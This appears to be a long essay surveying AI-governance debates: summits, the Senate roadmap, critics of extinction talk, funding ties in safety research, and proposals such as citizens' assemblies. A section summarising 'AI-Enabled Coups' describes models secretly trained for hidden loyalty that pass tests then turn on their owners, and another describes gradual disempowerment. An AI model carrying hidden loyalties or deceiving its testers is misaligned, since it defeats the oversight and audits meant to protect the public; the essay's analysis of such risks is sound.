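Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guests included ministers from the United States and China, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak's government had decided in advance to concentrate on frontier models, particularly the dangers of people misusing them or losing control of them.

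Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, and that it was dwelling on speculative risks from systems built by the same corporations that hoped to shape the rules. They wanted those workers and communities to have an equal say, and governments to deal with harms such as dismissal by algorithm and unfair loan decisions.

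The government answered that other risks mattered too, but that it was already working on them at home and through existing international bodies. Its guest list was broader than the letter might suggest, with dozens of universities and non-profit groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and AI Now itself, which sent Kak. The declaration that governments signed mentions bias, privacy and human rights as well as catastrophe. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a voluntary system for testing new models before release. AI Now got a seat at Bletchley, which it never did in Schumer's forums, but the government had chosen the subject before Kak arrived.

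### The Senate roadmap and the shadow report

Schumer and the three senators who had hosted the forums with him published their conclusions in a roadmap on 15 May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence, but were much vaguer about rules. Most of their recommendations encouraged a committee to "consider" or "explore" something, and they asked whether the law needs further liability standards without suggesting any. Their proposals on catastrophic risk were no firmer. They asked committees to define AGI more clearly, estimate how likely it is, and work out when the law should require testing before a model's release.

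Tech Policy Press found that almost all the reactions from civil-society groups were negative. Kak and Myers West of AI Now said that a long list of proposals could not replace enforceable law, and that the $32 billion risked concentrating the industry further. Some of that money would pay for a shared computing resource for researchers, which could free them from dependence on the large companies. But if the government rented the machines from those companies, the project could enrich them instead.

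*Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024) was the organised reply, a "shadow report" published on 20 May that AI Now wrote with a dozen other groups. They included the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Dozens more organisations and advocates endorsed the report. Axios (2024) quoted its central charge, that any legislative process beginning with "industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public and make AI's existing harms worse. The groups wanted publicly accountable regulation that stopped the technology companies from consolidating more power.

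Color of Change contributed to the shadow report even though its president had attended the sixth forum. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge attended the same forum, and his group's response was milder. It called the roadmap an important step forward that left key questions open, and supported many of the shadow report's goals.

EPIC complained that the roadmap failed to acknowledge the well-documented harms AI was already doing. That isn't quite fair, since the roadmap discusses fraud, deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and says that civil-rights law must apply to AI. But on discrimination, which researchers had been documenting for years, it says only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact".

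Lawfare reported that Schumer defended the roadmap by saying he had never meant it to produce legislation directly. He wanted to inform the committees, and he hoped they would have bipartisan bills ready to pass by the end of the year. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2024 and didn't provide the $32 billion. One of the few ideas in the roadmap that later became law addressed a present harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

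### The same objection in 2026

By 2026 the executives were warning of catastrophe more loudly, and governments were still inviting them. Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. No one spoke for workers or civil-rights groups in that part of the meeting, according to the list in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

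The critics' strongest theme, concentration of power, still came up at the UN Security Council meeting. Bengio, who has warned of extinction for years, named it as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also asked for a licensing system for frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Altman wanted common international standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Three of the four speakers ran or had founded AI companies, but they did not persuade the government that hosts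 most of the industry.

Donald Trump's meeting at the White House six days later fits the objection much better. He and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which each company sets up internal controls, works with an outside auditor to check them, and forms a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee it. In 2023 the White House had presented voluntary commitments as a step towards binding rules, whereas the new accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its provisions into law over time.

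At the same meeting where the AI companies made voluntary safety promises, Trump backed the rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The AI Now Institute began building a rival platform in July 2025, when it helped launch a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the official one, which AI Now's directors said was "written by Big Tech interests". On 19 October 2026 it held the People's AI Assembly in New York with More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet that covers working people. Press coverage collected by AI Now describes a crowd spilling onto the balconies to hear the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao. Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable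 and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

The assembly was a public meeting. The organisers chose the speakers, whereas a citizens' assembly draws its members by lot. AI Now also had some access to official forums by then. Kak had addressed a United Nations meeting on AI governance in September 2025, and Sarah Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026.

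### What a guest list can show about influence

A guest list proves only that the guests had access to policymakers. To show that they influenced policy, a critic has to find something a guest asked for in the resulting policy and show that it would not have been there otherwise.

Industry influence may well explain the $32 billion figure, since companies stood to gain from it, but the figure did not originate with the executives who dominated the opening forum in September 2023. The senators took it from the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, which had published its final report in 2021. According to the working group, everyone at the second forum supported spending at least that much, and business held only 8 of the 21 seats there. The supporters included the president of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, and a director from the AFL-CIO.

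Altman is a counterexample. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he wanted the government to license the most capable models, and he attended the opening forum in September, but the roadmap proposes no licences. Guests from outside industry did no better when they asked for rules that would bind companies. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to prove that an AI system was safe and fair before using it on a ward, and wanted nurses to have a legal right to bargain over it. The roadmap only encourages efforts to make sure that unions "are consulted". Lewis seems to have done better, since the senators endorsed the comprehensive privacy law he wanted. But some companies wanted one too, and Congress never passed it.

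Including ordinary people in these forums may change little. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, more individuals (161) than firms (106) responded, but the study concluded that, overall, policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns.

Officials also tend to invite people they already agree with, so the guest list may be a result of the policy rather than its cause. Support for a moratorium from Mamdani, the mayor of New York, doesn't show that AI Now had captured him, since a politician friendly to data centres would be unlikely to have come. Trump likewise favoured light regulation long before he met the chief executives in September.

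Critics have a stronger case when they look at what the organisers left out. Breaking up the cloud providers was never on the agenda at Schumer's forums, so no one had to win an argument against it. It is unclear who kept it off, and the idea may not have occurred to anyone in Schumer's office.

The September accord will be easier to judge than any of these meetings because it contains specific promises. If the companies choose lenient auditors and keep the reports private, and the government never writes the promises into law, the charge that the companies are policing themselves will be hard to answer. That charge would be much weaker if Congress gave inspectors powers that the companies had opposed.

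## The reply from people who take existential risk seriously

People who fear an AI catastrophe can accept most of what the critics say about who gets invited, lobbying and market power. They answer that none of it shows whether AI could escape human control, and that many people who warn of catastrophe would lose nothing if the AI companies closed. The critics' best rejoinder is that money and careers connect safety research to the laboratories.

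### An interested speaker can still be right

Evan Hubinger posted that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely took his post for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". The Spanish politician Alberto Garzón made the same complaint about the whole industry in *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), pointing out that AI companies' share prices had risen spectacularly through years of such announcements, and that the people giving the warning had the greatest financial incentive to carry on.

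AI bosses may benefit from warning about AI's dangers. That is a good reason to check their warnings with people who don't benefit, but the warnings may still be true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) propose a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

The companies' interest in talking about extinction is also less obvious than it looks. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control, which few firms would choose to tell investors. In Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely saw "some truth" in the charge that executives used talk of extinction to advertise their products or put off regulation. But he noticed that Sam Altman talked much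 less about such dangers as he came closer to power and profit. Before founding OpenAI, Altman had said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". If such warnings were a sales pitch, he cut back on them just as he had more to sell. His support for Amodei's call in September 2026 complicates this pattern, although he endorsed a slower pace without repeating his old prediction.

Critics have interests too. *Why smart people make weak arguments*, a Substack essay, argues that AI threatens the livelihoods of writers and academics, and that many of them have stopped checking the quality of arguments against it. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, the critics' claims would be refuted too.

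The science writer Philip Ball has a better objection. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best how dangerous it is. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that arguing about percentages already concedes too much. He is right that skill at training models doesn't make anyone an authority on human extinction. But this is a reason to examine engineers' arguments instead of deferring to them, and the arguments might turn out to be sound. Ball also says the industry imposed the extinction story, yet he traces it to Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

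### Warnings from outside company management

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are the best-known people who warn of existential risk from AI without running an AI company. Lovely interviewed all three in December 2025 for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* and found them still worried. All three have also criticised corporate power.

Meredith Whittaker noted that Hinton still had investments in AI start-ups when he left Google. In 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would make a few people much richer and most people poorer. He added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." In April 2025 he and Russell signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring of OpenAI that would weaken its non-profit's control.

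Bengio, a professor in Montreal, worries about who would control a very powerful AI, if anyone could. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories that governments from several countries would oversee, to develop defences against dangerous AI. He didn't want a single company or state to hold that power.

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, sees the danger in a mechanism that already operates in ordinary products. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he described social-media software that aims to maximise clicks. It can do that by showing people what they like, or by making their tastes more extreme and therefore easier to predict. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Russell fears that a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal would do the same kind of thing on a scale that people could not reverse.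 He has also compared corporations to such machines, citing the fossil-fuel industry as one that outmanoeuvred the public.

At least one insider was willing to lose a lot of money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew its threat to take the shares away.

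The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, takes the most extreme position. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) argues that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals its makers never intended, and that building one with anything like current methods should be expected to end in human extinction. MIRI wants governments to ban the development of such systems. A firm that might profit from the idea that its product is powerful would struggle to profit from a ban on it.

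All this answers the claim that the warning is merely a company line. Still, there are fewer independent opinions than names. Former employees no longer draw a salary from the company, but they often have the same training, friends and reading as the colleagues they left.

### A small chance of a very large loss

The simplest reason to take an uncertain catastrophe seriously is its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that unsafe AI products will certainly kill 10,000 people a year for the next decade, or 100,000 in all, and that there is also a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people in the same decade. The expected loss from extinction is 80 million lives, 800 times the loss from unsafe products. The two would be equal only if the chance of extinction were 1 in 80,000.

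These numbers are purely illustrative, but they count only people now alive.

A legislature, however, can't eliminate either danger just by funding work on it, so it has to ask how much a given effort would achieve. Suppose the same budget could either halve deaths from unsafe products, saving 50,000 people, or cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%. The second choice would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If the money cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, it would save 8,000, and the product-safety programme would be much better. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Some safety work might even raise the risk, as critics say happened when people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI.

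The arithmetic therefore supports giving catastrophe attention alongside present harms, which is roughly what the Center for AI Safety called for in its 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't support the stronger view of a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), who wrote that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". A family that loses a child this year has lost her whatever happens in 2040, and if the catastrophe never comes, the present harms will be the only ones people suffered.

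Critics reply that the probabilities are made up. Hinton's own estimates show how uncertain they are. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". There is no sample of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate a failure rate, as there is when an engineer tests a thousand valves.

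They also object that the method can justify anything. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, criticises longtermists for emphasising the most extreme risks and the far future. The standard example comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, which took 10 million billion as a low estimate of how many people might live on Earth in the future. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. By this reasoning, even the most doubtful scheme to protect the future would outweigh any programme to help living people, as long as someone claimed the scheme had a tiny chance of success.

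People who want to build AI faster can use the same arithmetic. If they multiply a small probability that AI will cure most diseases by the number of patients, every month of delay appears to do enormous harm. Marc Andreessen has written that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder".

The best defence is to reject the extreme versions of the expected-value argument. Someone who counts only living people and ignores probabilities below, say, one in a thousand can't use it to justify just any measure, but a 1% chance of extinction still matters a great deal. Andreessen's case against delay also differs from the case for caution, because a cure that arrives five years late still helps everyone born afterwards, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. A late cure doesn't help those who died waiting, though, and advocates of a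 pause should admit that. A government that declines to name a probability and does nothing is still acting as if the danger were negligible. The critics are right that multiplying the probability by the lives at stake adds no evidence. It shows why the probability matters, but people still have to argue about whether the danger is more than speculative.

### Lovely's left-wing case

Garrison Lovely has spent several years trying to persuade the left to count the danger of extinction by AI among its complaints about capitalism. His Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), opens with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent such an extinction as "speciesist". Lovely drew on interviews and correspondence with three dozen people, including Bengio and Deborah Raji. He concluded that the dispute between people worried about extinction and people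 worried about present harms obscures a more important divide between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane.

In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his own digest of the article, Lovely responds to the common sceptical argument that people could just unplug a dangerous machine. He says that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Companies already do risky things that the public wants them to stop. On this view, concentrated power is part of the danger, because a machine's owner may resist switching it off even if the machine doesn't.

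Lovely's main evidence that commercial pressure defeats good intentions is what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it 20% of the compute OpenAI had at the time. Within about a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which reportedly never received the promised compute. Critics could cite the same events to show that the company's safety talk was insincere, but Lovely thinks it may have been sincere and that competition made it worthless.

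In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Lovely describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" and calls the project to build it an "inequality engine" that uses huge amounts of capital to put other people out of work. He points out that this is the companies' stated aim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Someone who doubts that the companies will succeed can still object to the attempt.

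Christopher Webb's sympathetic review in Jacobin, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes how Lovely's book divides the debate. Worriers think AGI is possible and dangerous, accelerationists think it is possible and wonderful, and critics such as Emily Bender doubt that it is possible. Lovely calls himself a reformer. He blames "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability" both for chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves and for a possible loss of control over AI.

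The last of these causes is easy to address for both problems at once. Lovely wants legal protection for employees who report dangerous practices, and liability for companies that ignore recognised safety standards. Both would help injured users as much as they would help protect humanity from extinction. But competition and concentration are harder to reduce together. Splitting the largest companies would reduce their power but might leave more laboratories racing, while a single cautious monopoly would race less but be accountable to nobody. Lovely partly recognises this, since he thinks competition in general, including between countries, is a deeper cause of the danger than capitalism. He therefore wants domestic rules to lead to an agreement between the United States and China, which he admits is "utopian in some sense".

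Other writers on the left moved the same way in 2026. A veteran anti-war and anti-racism organiser argued on the progressive news site Common Dreams that AI speeds up every struggle the left already cares about, because it helps states watch people and helps armies automate killing. The organiser also saw a political problem in making AI do what people intend, since a system that perfectly obeys a dictator or a profit-seeking corporation may be a disaster for everyone else. On this account, progressives can believe the companies' warnings without trusting the companies alone to prevent a disaster.

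The organiser's proposal uses the industry's concentration to the public's advantage. Only a few companies make the best chips, and large data centres need permits, land and electricity, so governments know where to intervene. The organiser wants to halt new facilities for training the largest frontier models until their developers meet enforceable safety, labour and environmental standards, but would leave hospitals' and universities' computing alone. This is more precise than a general ban on data centres, but it would be hard to enforce because chips used to train a frontier model can later run a hospital's software, and vice versa.

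Common Dreams returned to the subject on 22 September with *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026), an article on whether the regulation then under discussion would come too late. A week later it published *Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?* (2026), which likens the AI race to a "global suicide pact" that no participant feels free to leave. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation's newsletter, Futrelle (2026) responded to a summer of security breaches with the advice to be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

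Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is sure that AI won't exterminate anyone, but thinks the idea that it could may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. If he is right, the warnings could hurt the firms that critics say they help.

### The case against near-term and long-term camps

Academics were arguing against separating AI's near-term and long-term risks well before ChatGPT. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Researchers had split into one group studying matters such as privacy and biased algorithms and another studying the possible effects of much more capable AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a mistake because today's rules and institutions will shape what people can do about later systems. For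 example, a regulator that has never made a company explain a biased hiring tool is unlikely to make one explain a more powerful system. They also argued that small failures now can show how larger ones might happen.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), arguing that the two labels mix up four questions about a problem: whether it comes from existing AI or more advanced systems, how long its effects will last, how certain researchers are about it, and how extreme it could be. People tend to assume that the answers go together, so that a problem with existing AI must be well understood and modest in scale.

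The false report of nuclear material on a merchant ship, which Timnit Gebru cited in 2026, shows why present harms and existential risks need not be separate concerns. Existing software made the error, its cause was ordinary, and the result could have been a war. Concentrated power also belongs to both categories, because it comes from today's industry and researchers can measure much of it, but its effects might last for generations. Critics of companies like Amazon and philosophers who study the far future could both have good reason to research it.

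The labels are also out of date. Hubinger talks about extinction within ten years, which isn't "long-term". Money and time would still be limited under better labels, though. Prunkl and Whittlestone can help a foundation describe the choice between a study of racial bias in lending and a study of whether models deceive their testers, but if it has only one grant to give, it must still choose one.

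### Who pays for safety research

Critics' most damaging reply is that people close to the laboratories make the choice. Their ties are well documented, often by the organisations themselves.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been one of the biggest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

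Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt joined Jaan Tallinn in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Bengio launched his non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 to keep its research free of commercial pressure. It received early money from Tallinn, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation and Open Philanthropy. So three funders of one of the industry's most independent critics had links to Anthropic.

The network extends into government. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies to work on AI policy. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they and several philanthropists would put more than $10 million into a fund for outside research on AI safety.

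Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues gave the most careful account of how this might affect ideas in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and described a community whose members recruit one another, judge one another's work and then spread through companies, universities and government. Such a community could shape ideas without any donor ordering a result. A student who wants to test whether a model hides its intentions can find a fellowship and perhaps later a very well-paid job at a laboratory, but no laboratory will be eager to hire a student who wants to study whether Amazon should be allowed to own part of Anthropic.

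Émile Torres (2026) makes a broader accusation in *AI Safety, Explained*, describing what "appears to be" a coordinated effort within this community to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Campaigners coordinate publicity all the time, including those who oppose data centres. Coordination has no bearing on whether Coxon was right, but it does matter to anyone who thought the many supporting posts were spontaneous.

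Safety groups answer that they disclose their ties and that their funders do not control their positions. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda through its fellows. METR, whose independence Gebru disputes, says it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI, which wants to shut down the companies' main project. Tallinn was funding work on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so his fear of AI may have led him to invest in the company, rather than the other way round.

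That is a fair defence of people's sincerity and their freedom to attack the laboratories, but a weaker defence of the subjects they choose to study. MIRI and Anthropic disagree about most things but agree on which question matters most, and researchers can argue fiercely while hardly any of them study market power. Donors with stakes in Anthropic will also have more to give if its shares do well, so the field of safety research gains from the success of a company it is supposed to judge. Donors could reduce that conflict of interest by giving up control of the shares, and could answer the complaint about subjects by also funding research on competition and ownership.

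## Views that combine the two concerns

Some people who study catastrophic AI risk already work on concentrated power, because they think control of AI by a few people could itself lead to catastrophe. Others oppose the race to build superintelligence because nobody asked the public, an objection they can hold without expecting extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is coming, and worry that governments will try to prevent it by entrusting AI to a handful of firms. AI Now and DAIR would probably agree with part of each view, judging by their earlier work.

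### Coups that need few people

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs many people to help, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep collecting taxes, and any of them may refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, so that military robots would pass every test and then turn on the government that bought them. A few people inside a company or a ministry could keep the best models to themselves and so plan, hack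 and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

Proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one independent supplier. The last proposal treats market concentration as a security problem, because if one company supplied the software for a whole army, a plotter would have to corrupt only that company.

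A dictatorship that began this way would fall outside the definition of existential risk, but people would be responsible for it, which fits Gebru's insistence on blaming builders instead of their machines. AI Now and DAIR would be more sceptical that software will soon be able to run an army. They might also object that company audits and shared access leave the same companies in charge.

### Gradual disempowerment

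*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require anyone to plot anything. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

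If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, a company that keeps its human staff will lose to one that doesn't. Households then earn less and have less influence over what the economy produces. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. AI could also replace police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

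Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would also spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying, as tobacco firms did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so there might be little warning.

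Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody intends it and every AI system does what its owner asks. In the milder version, people are rich but no longer decide much. In the worst version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption such accounts share. The political half of the argument also has exceptions. Norway has had oil wealth for half a century and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because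 they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections are safe only while the people needed to suppress them might refuse.

Being needed hasn't always protected people. Slave owners needed their slaves, and the electronics industry needs its badly paid cobalt miners. Workers gain power from being needed only when they can refuse to work. Writers on extraction have most to add on this point, because they study people who already have very little power to refuse.

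Part of the mechanism works without advanced AI. From 2016 the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used simple automated calculations to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand, and automation removed the people who might have noticed that a demand was wrong.

AI Now would recognise the feedback between wealth and lobbying, which it describes in its own account of corporate power. It would probably say that power is passing to the machines' owners rather than to the machines. The difference affects policy. Antitrust law is a good answer to a few owners having too much power, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition forces firms to replace their staff, breaking up the largest firms could speed the process up. Unions, AI Now's preferred force for change, would lose their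 leverage as employers stopped needing workers. Whittaker's point that companies can't build anything if their staff refuse will hold only until AI can do the staff's work, so staff have a reason to bargain soon.

### Torres on consent

Émile Torres, who developed the TESCREAL argument with Gebru, makes the democratic case in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published on 4 September 2026. Torres says that AI companies have never asked the public whether it wants their products, let alone superintelligence, and calls this "a tyranny of monumental proportions". In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let people around the world elect representatives to a governance board. OpenAI's board today consists of Altman and a small group that includes former executives, a retired general and a computer scientist. Torres calls the promise a lie, though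 an abandoned plan doesn't prove that.

In the essay, Torres uses the executives' own warnings against them. According to Torres, Amodei has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 25%. Torres asks what would happen if a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that its new compound might blow up North America. The police would surely intervene. The argument works even if Amodei's estimate is wrong. Someone who drives through a crowded street believing there is a one-in-four chance that his brakes have failed is behaving badly even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

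Torres also takes the danger itself seriously, and thinks the industry could also cause extinction by succeeding. In that scenario, the rich upload their minds to computers, and they and their machines replace everyone else. Torres cites Amodei's hope that AI might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations" and Altman's arrangement with a company that would preserve his brain. This is good evidence of what interests the two men, but weaker evidence that such hopes explain how they run their companies, which also have ordinary commercial reasons to build AI.

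The essay is too confident about what the public wants. It cites a Glassdoor survey in which the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%, and a Pew study in which half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Neither survey measured support for shutting the companies down. Meanwhile, more than a billion people a month were using ChatGPT by June 2026, according to a passage by the political theorist Hélène Landemore in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, though people can use a chatbot and still oppose superintelligence.

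Garrison Lovely made the same objection in November, after Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and said it should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that replacing people with machines is incompatible with democracy and that "No one voted for this". But democracies generally let companies launch products, such as the smartphone, without a vote and regulate them afterwards. AI needs different treatment only if it could do grave and irreversible harm to people who never chose to use it. The argument from consent therefore still depends on how dangerous AI is, although it changes who has to answer that question.

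Gebru would presumably accept most of what Torres says about consent and the industry's beliefs. She would be less comfortable with Torres's use of Amodei's 25% estimate, since she regards talk of all-powerful machines as marketing.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Landemore, who teaches at Yale, has been working on a way to consult the public. In June 2023, she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang made an early case for drawing citizens by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the latest version, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. It was co-written by Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and appeared days after the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

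She and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two laboratories each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. A laboratory that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. It should slow down if *p* is above two-thirds. An inspector both laboratories trust could raise *p* above two-thirds without punishing anyone.

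If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust is no longer enough to make both sides slow down. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on governments and companies believing that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. Many officials in Washington and Beijing seem to believe the opposite.

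Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. The best argument in Landemore and Tang's proposal is that such evaluators can't reassure a laboratory's rivals if the laboratory hires them and sets the limits they apply. AI Now, which has long distrusted audits that companies control, would agree. But citizens drawn by lot would still need technical experts to inspect a model, and someone would have to choose and pay those experts.

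Ordinary people may be better suited to other tasks. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. But governments may not follow an assembly's advice. Ireland's parliament took up its citizens' assembly's advice on abortion, and a referendum changed the constitution in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but weakened or dropped many of them. Each of these assemblies reported to one national government, whereas no government would be obliged to respond to a global assembly.

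Landemore has also suggested using the companies' own models to ask their users what they think about AI. This would reach far more people than any assembly could, but AI Now would have good reason to object, because the companies could influence both the questions and the record of the answers.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

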